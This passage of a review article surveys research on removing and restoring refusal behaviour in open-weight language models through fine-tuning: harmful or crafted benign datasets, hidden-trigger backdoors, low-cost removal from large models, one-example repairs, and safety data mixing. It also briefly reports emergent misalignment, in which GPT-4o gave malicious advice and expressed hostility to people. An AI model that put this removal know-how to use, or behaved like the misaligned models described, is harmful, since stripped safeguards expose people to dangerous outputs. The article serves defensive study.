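| Qwen2.5 7B | Full | 100 | 7.3% | 63.6% | 74.3 | 69.7 |
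| Qwen2.5 7B | Full | 5,000 | 7.3% | 57.9% | 74.3 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | LoRA | 100 | 7.3% | 4.5% | 74.3 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | LoRA | 5,000 | 7.3% | 9.1% | 74.3 | 71.7 |

Training Llama 3.1 on 100 ordinary examples can destroy its safety behaviour or leave it slightly safer than before, as measured by the same test. The number of examples needed to remove safety behaviour therefore means very little without the training method and the resulting loss of ability.

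For the released Llama 3.1, as for the copy trained on 10,000 safety examples, none of these runs meets both a 50% threshold and a 10% limit on lost MMLU score. With a 40% threshold, LoRA on 5,000 examples would succeed, and the number of examples needed with LoRA would be between 100 and 5,000. For Qwen2.5, full fine-tuning on 100 examples again meets both conditions, with a loss of about 6% on MMLU.

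The Qwen result is also more worrying for a company that fine-tunes in good faith. A company that tests its finished model would probably notice Llama's MMLU score dropping to 28. Qwen's drop from 74.3 to 69.7 is easy to accept as a side effect of specialising a model, and the company couldn't tell from it that the model now answers most harmful requests.

More data didn't always make the attack more successful. With full fine-tuning, both models complied slightly less often after 5,000 examples than after 100. Their general ability had fallen much further by then, and a badly damaged model may be unable to write an answer that a judge will count as harmful. Qi and colleagues suggested a similar explanation when more passes over Alpaca didn't make their models more harmful.

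Safety also collapsed under full fine-tuning on Dolly, where 100 examples raised attack success to 66.9% for Llama 3.1 and 73.6% for Qwen2.5. The collapse did not depend on how the model had learned to refuse. Guo and colleagues gave one copy of Llama 3.1 additional safety training with DPO, which lowered its attack success rate to 0%, but 100 Alpaca examples raised it to 67.0%. Using 5,000 examples added less than a percentage point.

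To check whether any recently trained skill would be as easy to lose, they also trained both models on science questions and then on 100 Alpaca examples. Science accuracy fell from 90.9% to 77.4% for Llama 3.1 and from 96.1% to 91.4% for Qwen2.5. These losses are noticeable, particularly for Llama, but the models lost far more of their refusals. The discussion of the mechanisms of small datasets covers the reasons for this difference and how easily the same researchers later restored the refusals.

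Other researchers have found ordinary data much less destructive. In *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, plain fine-tuning on Alpaca lowered the safety score of Llama 3.1 8B from 92.1% to 79.4% on the prompts from Qi and colleagues. That corresponds to roughly 21% unsafe answers, compared with 75.4% in the experiments by Guo and colleagues on the same model and prompts. Differences in training settings and judges could account for a gap this size. The measured damage also depends on the choice of test, since the same fine-tuned model's score on SORRY-Bench fell much further, from 78.9% to 34.8%.

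The paper's main experiment used harmless examples that the researchers had prepared to weaken refusal. Fine-tuning on a thousand of them lowered Llama 3.1's score on the prompts from Qi and colleagues from 92.1% to 39.4%. Because the examples were designed to have this effect, the result is weak evidence about accidental damage. But it is a problem for a company that sells fine-tuning and relies on screening uploads for harmful text, since these examples contain none.

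The choice of judge also affects the results of these experiments. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) scored 91,090 answers to harmful prompts both by searching for refusal phrases and with Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta. The answers came from experiments with small fine-tuning datasets. The two methods gave different results for 9,653 answers, or about 11%. In 92% of these cases, the answer contained no refusal phrase but Llama Guard rated it safe, so phrase matching would count it as successful removal.

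### Larger and newer models

Most of these measurements come from models with 7 to 9 billion weights released in 2023 or 2024. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to much larger models. Larger models could be harder to change, or they could learn compliance from fewer examples, and results from small models can't show which.

*LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* covers the widest range of model sizes, testing its prepared examples on 13 open-weight models with 0.6 to 72 billion weights and on three small commercial models from Google and OpenAI. Safety scores fell by about 50 points on average. The table gives four of the results, again on the prompts from Qi and colleagues.

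| Model | Safety score before | Safety score after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.1% | 39.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.1% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 95.5% | 58.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 97.0% | 52.1% |

Being larger or newer did not protect these models much. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, started with a nearly perfect score and lost about as many points as Llama 3.1. Qwen2.5 32B lost fewer, but it differs from the others in much more than size. For commercial models, whose providers don't allow full fine-tuning, the researchers used the complete dataset, so the Gemini figure isn't based on a thousand examples. They also made no attempt to preserve general ability, so the scores show only that the models stopped refusing. Some of these runs might fail a 10% limit on lost ability.

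There is less evidence for models released in 2026. The most relevant result concerns Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that is far larger than the models above. Researchers from Constellation, the Anthropic Fellows Program, Brown University and several other institutions evaluated it in April 2026. The computing for their fine-tuning experiment cost less than $500, according to Nexairi Mentis in *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*. After about ten hours of work, the model's refusal rate had dropped from 100% to 5%, with its core capabilities intact. The 100% figure can't apply to every kind of harmful request, because the same evaluation found that Kimi refused requests about weapons significantly less often than GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did.

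The Kimi result is given in dollars and hours, which can't be converted into a number of examples, so it can't be compared directly with the others. It does show that an individual could afford to remove safety behaviour from one of the strongest open-weight models of its time, even though $500 is far more than the 20 cents of 2023.

Removing safety behaviour from a model of a given size no longer takes much computing. Volkov (2024), in *Badllama 3*, put the GPU time needed at hundreds of hours in 2022, tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. Training is sometimes unnecessary. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, got past two safeguards against harmful fine-tuning without any fine-tuning.

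## How much data restores it

In January 2026, Zhang, He and colleagues reported restoring refusal with one training example, the smallest published figure, in models that were complying with more than 95% of harmful requests. Three months later, Zhang, Li and colleagues trained damaged models on hundreds of examples and recovered only part of their safety behaviour. Both results are probably right, because the two groups used very different data and measured recovery against different starting points.

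### Restoration with one example

Zhang, He and colleagues removed refusal from three open-weight models by fine-tuning them on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers. They then trained each model on a single refusal for ten passes (ten gradient steps). They repeated the experiment with 1,000 harmful examples. The table shows the attack success rates on the 330 prompts from Qi and colleagues.

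| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | Then one refusal | After 1,000 harmful examples | Then one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% | 99.4% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% | 100.0% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% | 100.0% | 10.6% |

All three models ended below their starting rate, and ten times as much harmful data made almost no difference. The repair also preserved the models' other skills. In some runs, the researchers mixed the 100 harmful examples into ordinary training data for a task, such as writing database queries or summarising conversations. One refusal repaired these models about as well and lowered their task scores by at most 0.2 points.

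The method also worked on larger models. Versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights all recovered within ten passes. GPT-4.1 went from 96.4% to 0% with ten examples, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts.

An attacker who anticipated the repair could not easily block it either. In one test, the harmful training data included the question that the researchers later used for the repair, with an answer that recommended bribing security staff. In another, the data taught the models to comply whenever a request contained a hidden trigger, which was absent from the repair example. Llama 3.1 returned to 0% in both tests, and the other two models again ended below their original rates.

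To choose the example from their 256 candidates, Zhang, He and colleagues looked for the $s$ that minimised

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in H}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_s(\cdot \mid x)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{x \in T}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_*(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_s(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original safe model, $\pi_*$ is the damaged model and $\pi_s$ is the damaged model after training on $s$. $H$ is a set of harmful questions, $T$ is a set of ordinary task questions, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two models' answer probabilities differ. The first term is small if the repaired model responds to harmful questions as the original did, and the second is small if it has kept what it learned about the task. This search requires the original model, but reusing the published example does not.

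One example chosen without a search usually restores most of the safety behaviour but may not restore all of it. The researchers took a copy of Llama 2 with an attack success rate of 95.2% and tried to repair it with refusals from 11 categories of harm, one at a time. A refusal about illegal activity lowered the rate to 0.6%, but one about malware left it at 16.4% and one about financial advice at 15.2%. Only five of the 11 brought it below 5%. Three broadly worded examples worked better, lowering it to 0%, 0% and 0.3%.

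The exact wording seems to matter less than the breadth of the question. When the researchers searched a public dataset from Anthropic, the best example they found paired "Tell me something bad" with "I don't understand what you're asking for." The reply is barely a refusal, but the pair also took Llama 3.1 to 0%. Adding more safety examples brought little further improvement and noticeably reduced performance on the task.

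Zhang, He and colleagues did not test the repaired models on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so the amount of over-refusal is unknown. The steady task scores rule out a model that refuses everything. But all three models in the table refused more harmful requests after the repair than they did originally, and they may also refuse more harmless ones. In a related experiment, the researchers applied a similar correction directly to the weights of Llama 2, at adjustable strength. Strengths between about 1.0 and 1.2 restored safety without reducing task performance, but above 1.2 the model rejected too many harmless requests.

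The repaired models may also refuse differently from the originals. The original Llama 3.1 answered a request about pipe bombs by explaining that making one is illegal and extremely dangerous. The repaired version declined in one sentence and added "Please follow safety guidelines", which repeats the end of its single training example almost word for word.

Apart from the hidden trigger, the researchers did not try requests reworded to get around refusal, and they did not attack the repaired models a second time. A second attack matters little if the attacker already has an unrestricted copy of an open-weight model, but it matters more to a company that repairs a customer's fine-tuned model and then lets the customer train it further. This is one reason other researchers try to build safeguards that survive retraining. A model that scores 0% on 330 prompts may also still comply with some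 harmful requests. If it complied with one in 200, it would have about a 19% chance of refusing all 330.

The experiment also does not give a fair ratio of removal data to restoration data, because Zhang, He and colleagues searched for the best refusal but not for the most damaging harmful example or the smallest harmful set that would remove the safety behaviour.

### Ten and fifty examples after ordinary fine-tuning

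Guo and colleagues repaired models that had lost their refusals through training on ordinary data. After full fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, ten safety examples brought attack success back to 0% in both Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5; after 5,000 ordinary examples, fifty were enough. Based on the reported batch sizes and passes, the fifty-example repair took 35 gradient steps, compared with 1,250 for the training that removed the refusals. The researchers report no smaller repair sets, so the true minimum may be lower.

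Guo and colleagues restored some of the lost refusals without training by making the damaged Llama models begin every answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". Attack success fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model that had previously trained on 10,000 safety examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the one that had trained on 256. This suggests that training on ordinary data had left much of the models' ability to refuse intact, which helps to explain why so few examples can restore refusals. But a fixed apology would also spoil answers to harmless questions, and anyone running their own copy of the model can leave it out.

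The side effects of the 50-example repair depended on how the model had lost its refusals. After LoRA fine-tuning on 5,000 ordinary examples, the repair changed scores on three ability tests by about two points at most. After full fine-tuning, it sometimes did more harm. Among the models that had been trained on 10,000 safety examples, Llama's score on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage, fell from 66.5 to 55.8, and Qwen's fell from 78.6 to 65.5. Llama's new score is not far above the 50 expected from random guessing. The models that had been trained on 256 safety examples did not lose points on this test, so the side effects are hard to predict.

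Guo and colleagues measured attack success after repair only on the prompts from Qi and colleagues. Ten examples may not restore refusal on StrongREJECT, a harder test on which even Meta's released Llama 3.1 often complied. Guo and colleagues also didn't measure over-refusal.

### Partial recovery with preference pairs

Zhang, Li and colleagues studied a harder situation, in which a company adopts a model from a stranger without knowing how its refusals were removed. They removed safety behaviour from Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 with each of six training methods, then tried to repair every resulting model with each of the same six methods. For the repairs, they sampled two public preference datasets evenly across categories of harm, taking 950 pairs in 19 categories from one and 500 pairs in 10 categories from the other.

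Repair generally restored some, but not all, of Llama 3.1's safety behaviour when the removal had worked. DPO was the most effective method overall, though it did less well when the safety behaviour had been removed with LoRA or with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that uses less memory. DPO also tended to reduce Llama's general ability.

The sample of 500 pairs worked less well than the sample of 950. On copies of Llama 3.1 broken with LoRA or closely related methods, repairs with LoRA and three similar methods reduced the share of unsafe answers by at most 20 percentage points. Some of these repairs did serious damage. In the worst case the researchers describe, a LoRA repair cut Llama's average score on four ability tests from 77.5 to 55.8, which they attribute to worse instruction-following.

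Some attempted repairs made models less safe. Gemma 2 had resisted most of the removal methods, and only ORPO had thoroughly removed its safety behaviour. When Zhang, Li and colleagues used LoRA, QLoRA or ORPO to repair copies that had kept their refusals, the share of unsafe answers increased. A company that repairs every model it downloads without first testing whether it needs repair could therefore make a safe model less safe.

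The same researchers also alternated removal and restoration on Llama 3.1 for five rounds, using ORPO each time. With the 950 pairs, restoration worked well at first, but each removal produced fewer unsafe answers than the one before, and each restoration left more. General ability declined modestly. With the 500 pairs, the first restoration only reduced unsafe answers from 74% to 63%, and the rate later settled at about 77% whichever way the researchers trained the model.

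These results suggest that repeatedly patching the same copy brings diminishing returns. Removal becomes weaker in later rounds, but this does little to protect an open-weight model, because an attacker can always start again from the developer's original weights.

### Why the results differ

The content of the training data probably explains most of the disagreement. Zhang, He and colleagues and Guo and colleagues trained their damaged models on plain refusals. In a public preference dataset, the preferred answer only has to be less harmful than the rejected one, so it might be a refusal, a vague warning or a partly harmful reply. A model trained on such pairs gets a much less consistent signal.

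One of Zhang, Li and colleagues' experiments supports this explanation. In the alternating rounds, they swapped the answers in the removal set so that standard refusals became the preferred ones. The swapped set restored safety better than either public sample, with the same model, training method and test. It had another advantage, because its questions were the ones used to break the model. But such a match can't be essential, because the other study's single question about security checks worked even though it did not match the harmful training data in most of the experiments.

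The training method also matters, and the best one depends on the data. Supervised fine-tuning and ORPO train a model to reproduce the preferred answer token by token, which is efficient if that answer is always a refusal. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that, with more varied answers, these methods learn superficial wording, whereas DPO learns from the comparison between preferred and rejected answers and generalises better. Their explanation fits the results, but they did not test it separately.

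The two groups also used different tests. Before any tampering, Llama 3.1 gave unsafe answers to 35% of the 1,900 questions that Zhang, Li and colleagues used, but to 1.5% of the prompts in the one-example study. The larger test includes requests for legal, financial and health advice, which many models will answer. Full recovery on that test therefore means returning to 35%, rather than to near zero.

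The amount of harmful training seems to matter less. In the one-example study, Llama 2 recovered within ten passes whether the researchers had used 10, 100 or 1,000 harmful examples. But a few dozen refusals can't restore the general knowledge and skills a model has lost, as Guo and colleagues' MMLU scores showed.

A company that mainly wants its model to refuse again should therefore start with a small number of broadly worded refusals, then check that the model still answers harmless questions. Adding safety examples during the original fine-tuning might make the repair unnecessary.

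### Adding back a difference in weights

An older method uses no refusals at all. Bhardwaj, Anh and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, repaired fine-tuned models by adding a fixed set of numbers to their weights. They called the method RESTA, and its basic form is

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{lost}} + \gamma\,(\theta_{\text{safe}} - \theta_{\text{broken}}).$$

Here $\theta_{\text{lost}}$ contains the weights of the fine-tuned model that needs repair, and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ contains those of the original safe model, the 7-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2. The researchers created $\theta_{\text{broken}}$ by removing refusal from a copy of the safe model, so the difference in brackets mostly reflects safety behaviour. They could not subtract the weights of a model from before safety training, because developers usually train for safety and helpfulness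 together, and the difference would have reflected both. The constant $\gamma$, which sets the strength of the repair, was 0.5 throughout.

Removing the copy's safety behaviour took 100 harmful examples. RESTA therefore needs as much data as a removal does, and it is practical only because removal takes little data. Once Bhardwaj and colleagues had computed the difference, they could reuse it for every task without collecting more data. They needed one version for models fine-tuned with LoRA and another for fully fine-tuned models.

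The researchers tested the repair on models fine-tuned for five purposes: following instructions in English, Chinese or Hindi, writing code, and solving mathematics problems. On average across three existing safety tests, it reduced harmful answers from 18.6% to 5.1% in models fine-tuned with LoRA and from 9.2% to 1.5% in models with full fine-tuning. The repaired models kept most of their skill at the task. In some cases the researchers got better results by first setting a random 30% of the fine-tuning changes to zero and scaling up the rest.

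They also wrote their own 550-question test, on which the rates fell from 33.6% to 12.2% and from 22.2% to 4.3%. That result is less independent because the 100 harmful questions they used to break the copy came from the same set.

These starting rates are far below the 95% or more in the one-example study, so RESTA had less damage to undo. The method also requires the original weights, so it mainly helps a company that could reload the original model but wants to keep what fine-tuning added.

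### Repairing reasoning models

Training a model to reason at length before it answers can also weaken its safety behaviour, even if nobody intends it. In November 2026, Latif and colleagues tried to repair this damage in VibeThinker-3B, a small open-weight model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B. They judged the visible reasoning together with the final answer, since a model can write out harmful instructions while reasoning and then refuse. By this measure, 10.5% of Qwen2.5-3B's responses were unsafe, compared with 15.4% of VibeThinker's.

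Latif and colleagues used only 30 unique prompts for the repair, half harmful and half harmless, and wrote no model answers for them. After the repair, the rate was 9.9%, slightly below the Qwen model's. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement ran from 3.5 to 7.6 percentage points. Accuracy on 200 mathematics problems hardly changed, from 93.0% to 92.5%.

Although the method used only 30 prompts, it required a lot of computation. In every round, each of 30 altered copies of the model wrote ten new answers. Claude Opus 4.8 graded them, and for harmful prompts it often graded the reasoning and the answer separately. The full run of 300 rounds produced 90,000 answers, or about 60 million tokens. The researchers kept the version from round 150, after 45,000 answers. Supervised training on a single refusal uses a tiny fraction of this computation, but it has not been shown to work on VibeThinker.

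Latif and colleagues also trained VibeThinker with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, on a larger set of 1,000 prompts. The unsafe rate barely changed, from 15.4% to 15.2%, and accuracy on the mathematics problems fell to 88.0%. However, the GRPO run generated far fewer answers, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better given equal resources.

The successful repair comes from a single training run, and the same Claude model graded responses during training and judged them in the final test. The researchers had also looked at results on the test prompts while developing the method. The reward discouraged refusals of harmless requests, but the researchers didn't properly test for over-refusal.

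The repaired VibeThinker was tested on reworded requests, which the one-example study did not include. The most effective of 20 rewording styles, which included slang, ciphers and translation, got it to fulfil 23.4% of harmful requests. The highest figure for the original VibeThinker was 58.8%. The two sets of measurements may have used different settings, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

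Supervised training on worked examples can produce larger changes in reasoning models. Latif and colleagues cite STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples whose answers include reasoning about safety. Training on it raised a 7-billion-weight reasoning model's average safety score across four tests from 45.4% to 93.3%. That model started out much less safe than VibeThinker, and the tests were different, so the two results can't be compared directly. Both results show that reasoning models can be made safer without repeating their original training, but neither establishes how small the dataset could be.

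### Reversing emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning sometimes causes damage beyond compliance with harmful requests. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then began to give malicious advice and express hostility towards people in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this kind of broad misbehaviour from narrow training emergent misalignment.

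OpenAI researchers reported later that year, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, that a few hundred benign examples were enough to reverse emergent misalignment. That is far fewer than the 6,000 examples that caused it, though neither figure is a measured minimum. The number of benign examples can't be compared directly with the counts for restoring refusal, because the researchers mainly measured malicious answers to ordinary questions. A model could stop giving those answers and still comply with harmful requests.

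## Mixing safety data into training

Training on ten or fifty examples of refusal can repair a damaged model, but a company may prefer to prevent the damage. The original developer can add safety examples before anyone else fine-tunes the model, hoping that refusal will survive later training. Or whoever fine-tunes it later can add safety examples to their own dataset, a practice called safety data mixing.

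### The safety share

Suppose a company has $n_t$ examples of its own task and adds $n_s$ examples of safe answers to harmful requests. Ordinary fine-tuning on the combined set minimises

$$L(\theta) = (1-r)\,\bar{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + r\,\bar{L}_{\text{safety}}(\theta), \qquad r = \frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t},$$

where the two terms with bars are the average losses on each kind of example. The number $r$ is the safety share. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, write the same objective with the task loss at full weight and the safety loss multiplied by $r/(1-r)$, which is about 0.11 at a share of 10%.

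A hundred safety examples make up 10% of a dataset of 1,000 examples and 0.1% of a dataset of 100,000. A company with few safety examples can give them more weight by repeating them or multiplying their loss, but neither method makes the examples more varied.

### Early experiments

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. They started from Meta's first LLaMA model, which had no safety training, so they were teaching refusal rather than preserving it. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000, or about 2.4% to 4.8% of the training data, reduced it substantially.

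Adding safety data hardly changed general ability. The BoolQ score was 77.2 without it and 77.1 with 2,000 examples. But the model trained with 2,000 safety examples was overly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts, such as questions about killing weeds and shooting a photo. Safety examples phrased as questions gave less protection against harmful instructions than examples phrased as instructions did.

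Two methods from 2024 were meant for companies that sell fine-tuning, whose customers might upload harmful examples. In one of them, *Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), the provider alternates between training steps on safety data and steps on the customer's data. The researchers tested this on a Llama 2 model with customer data that was 10% harmful. With no safety steps, the model gave harmful answers to 51.6% of test prompts. Splitting the steps equally lowered this only to 46.0%, and using safety data for nine steps in ten lowered it to 37.3%.

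Lisa therefore adds a penalty for moving far from the weights $w_t$ at which the previous phase ended. In the safety phase, for example, it minimises

$$f(w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert w - w_t\rVert^2,$$

where $f$ is the loss on safety data and $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty. This reduced harmful answers by up to 6.5 percentage points more than alternation alone, and task accuracy fell by less than half a point.

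The other method, BackdoorAlign, needs very few safety examples. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, mixed 11 of them with 100 harmful examples. They put the same secret string of 150 random tokens in front of each safety example so the model would associate the string with refusing. The provider then adds the string to every conversation without showing it to the customer.

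Training Llama 2 on the 100 harmful examples alone raised its attack success rate to 94.9%. Adding the 11 safety examples lowered the rate to 34.9% without the string and to 3.6% with the string, which is close to the original model's rate. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the three rates were 75.6%, 60.0% and 14.9%. These rates come from searching for refusal phrases, so they may be somewhat inaccurate. The method also depends on the provider controlling both the training and every later conversation.

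Lisa and BackdoorAlign can both make the model worse at the customer's task. In the database-task comparison by Zhang, He and colleagues, undefended fine-tuning raised attack success to 15.4%. Lisa held it to 12.0%, but the task score fell from 99.4 to 94.3. BackdoorAlign held it to 6.9%, but the task score fell to 91.5. The researchers were comparing these methods with their own one-example repair, and both methods might have done better with more tuning.

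### A fixed number or a fixed share

Bianchi and colleagues varied the safety data but kept the ordinary data at 20,000 examples, so their result could mean either that a model needs 500 safety examples or that safety examples must make up 2.4% of its training data. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports an experiment that kept the safety data at 4,000 examples and varied the general data from 4,000 to 20,000. The safety gain shrank as the general data grew, although more general data better preserved general ability. This suggests that a fixed number of safety examples has less effect when mixed with more general data.

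*Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) reports a similar pattern for preference data. Every mixture that included general preference pairs produced a less safe model than the alternative without them.

A fixed share of safety data isn't enough either. In *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated customers who each uploaded 1,000 examples, some of them harmful, and gave each defence 100 safety examples. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers from Google's Gemma 3 4B after fine-tuning. SafeGrad is the researchers' own method.

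| Harmful examples in the upload | No defence | Plain mixing | Lisa | SafeGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 34.9% | 3.1% | 13.1% | 3.3% |
| 100 | 51.0% | 16.7% | 26.8% | 3.9% |
| 150 | 53.0% | 24.2% | 36.5% | 4.3% |
| 200 | 54.1% | 32.7% | 43.3% | 4.4% |
| 250 | 53.8% | 37.5% | 44.5% | 4.2% |

Harmful answers increase twelvefold from the top to the bottom of the plain mixing column, even though the number of safety examples (100) and their share (about 9%) stay the same. The amount of safety data needed depends on how strongly the rest of the dataset trains the model towards harmful answers. Safety data was sufficient here when there were twice as many safety examples as harmful ones, but not when the numbers were equal.

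SafeGrad gets more out of the same data by changing the updates. At each step it computes one gradient from the customer's data, $g_{\text{user}}$, and one from the safety data, $g_{\text{safe}}$. If they point in opposing directions, it removes the opposing part of the customer's gradient:

$$g'_{\text{user}} = g_{\text{user}} - \frac{g_{\text{user}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{safe}}.$$

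SafeGrad also trains the model to match the original model's full next-token probabilities on the safety prompts, which carry more information than a single written refusal. With 100 harmful examples in the uploaded data, ten safety examples kept the rate of harmful answers to 4.6%. When ordinary supervised loss replaced probability matching, ten safety examples left the rate at 31.5%, and it took at least 100 to reach comparable safety. SafeGrad needs less safety data but more computation, using nearly four times as much GPU memory-time as undefended fine-tuning.

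When a fine-tuning dataset contains no harmful examples, adding a modest share of safety data seems to be enough. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 with between 0 and 30% safety data, keeping the total number of examples fixed. About 10% worked best, and larger shares often made the models less safe. On one test, after training on school mathematics, Llama 3's rate of harmful answers rose from 0.86% to 8.07% as the share approached 30%. Fang and colleagues suggest that too much safety data adds noise that blurs the model's safety boundaries, but they didn't test this explanation.

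Overall, the share of safety examples is a better guide than their number, as expected from the loss function, but the share needed rises with the amount of harmful data in the set. None of these experiments greatly enlarged the same dataset while keeping its share of safety examples constant, so they don't show whether a company with a million task examples needs 100,000 safety examples or far fewer.

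### Choosing the safety examples

Fang and colleagues generated their safety data with the model they were protecting, because developers seldom publish the data they used for safety training. A company might more naturally download a public safety dataset, but this can backfire badly. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on seven ordinary tasks, adding one safety example for every 100 task examples, or roughly 70 to 100 safety examples in all. They chose these from two public datasets, BeaverTails and Aegis, either at random or with their own selection method. The table shows average attack success rates.

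| Model | Task data only | BeaverTails, random | BeaverTails, selected | Aegis, random | Aegis, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 20.2% | 59.2% | 13.7% | 7.5% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.1% | 50.1% | 12.3% | 13.8% | 4.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.8% | 88.3% | 62.4% | 37.8% | 30.0% |

Adding random examples from BeaverTails was worse than adding nothing. Fang and colleagues found the same with a 10% share, which raised Llama 3's average rate of harmful answers from 6.3% to 31.6%. Both groups blame noisy or low-quality examples. Even examples from Aegis raised Llama 3's rate, to 53.7%, when the researchers picked those with the longest answers.

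The selection method favours examples that teach the model something it doesn't already do. It compares the model's internal activations for the dataset's safe answer with those for the model's own answer, and picks the examples where the safe answer is much closer to a typical refusal than the model's own answer is. In a simpler test that supports this idea, the researchers paired every harmful prompt with the same one-sentence refusal. Prompts that the model had been answering protected it better than prompts it already refused.

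Fang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using model-generated safety data. Some of the answers that Llama 3 generated for its own safety data were unsafe. After fine-tuning, the model gave 5.0% harmful answers if those examples had been deleted and 0.6% if the unsafe answers had been rewritten as safe ones. For OLMo 2, whose original safety data is public, the generated data worked about as well as the original, with 0.5% and 0.6% harmful answers respectively.

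### Usefulness and over-refusal

Mixing in a small share of safety data usually does little harm to task performance. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy generally changed by no more than about two percentage points with 1% safety data. With 10%, most of the losses Fang and colleagues measured were below one point, but Mistral's score fell from 82.4% to 73.1% on a test of working out what pronouns refer to.

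Over-refusal is harder to avoid. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues raised the safety share in a mathematics dataset, the models that became safer generally also refused harmless requests more often. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* reported the same problem with a safety share of about 9%, close to the level that Fang and colleagues recommend. Fang's team measured harmful answers and task accuracy, neither of which would reveal over-refusal.

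Enlarging the safety set without adding general data can increase over-refusal. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a separate safety stage for a small Brazilian Portuguese model. Its developers raised the number of harmful prompts used for its refusal examples from 50 to 465 but kept the amount of general data the same. The general share fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled, though on a test of only 34 harmless prompts. In a later sweep, safety held up with general data at up to 30% of the mix and weakened from 40%, but over-refusal kept falling until 50%, so no single mix was best for both.

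### Safety data added beforehand

A developer who publishes a model's weights can add as much safety data as it likes before release. Guo and colleagues gave models 256 or 10,000 extra safety examples, and all of these models had a 0% attack success rate before fine-tuning. To show how much the extra data helps, the table compares their rates after ordinary fine-tuning with the figures already given for the released versions.

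| Model | Later fine-tuning on Alpaca | Released version | With 256 extra | With 10,000 extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 examples, full | 75.4% | 85.7% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5,000 examples, full | 71.2% | 74.8% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 58.8% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 examples, full | 63.6% | 72.4% | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5,000 examples, full | 57.9% | 69.4% | 57.6% |
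| Qwen2.5 7B | 5,000 examples, LoRA | 9.1% | 21.2% | 16.7% |

Increasing the extra safety data from 256 to 10,000 examples lowered attack success after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples by 26 points for Llama and 5 points for Qwen. But in all six comparisons with the released versions, which had no extra safety data, the model with 256 extra examples ended up less safe, and it isn't obvious why. For Qwen, even 10,000 extra examples brought no clear benefit over the released version. The larger set also lowered Llama's MMLU score from 68.6 to 63.1 before the ordinary fine-tuning began.

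Extra data seems to help more when the model starts with little safety training. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* describes an experiment in which the base version of Llama 2 7B was trained on 52,000 general conversations plus up to 7,700 safety examples. After further fine-tuning on Alpaca, the model gave harmful answers to 56.3% of prompts if its earlier training had included 1,000 randomly chosen safety examples, 41.3% with 5,000 and 32.3% with all 7,700.

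The same experiment compares safety data given beforehand with safety data mixed into the later fine-tuning. The researchers mixed a 3% share of safety data into the two ordinary datasets and about ten safety examples into the harmful one. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers.

| Later fine-tuning data | No safety data | 7,700 beforehand | Mixed in | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 55.3% | 32.3% | 31.7% | 21.7% |
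| Chat summaries | 55.7% | 29.7% | 17.7% | 2.7% |
| 100 harmful examples | 75.3% | 64.0% | 49.0% | 44.3% |

Mixing safety examples into training worked at least as well as giving the model safety data beforehand, and it took far fewer examples. Against the harmful dataset, mixing in about ten examples worked better than giving 7,700 beforehand, although neither made the model safe. Using both methods worked best in every case.

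### Similarity to the later task

That experiment mainly tested whether safety training lasts longer when it resembles the later task less. The researchers ranked the safety examples by how closely the model's internal representations of them matched those of the later fine-tuning data, then built safety sets of equal size from the most similar and the least similar examples.

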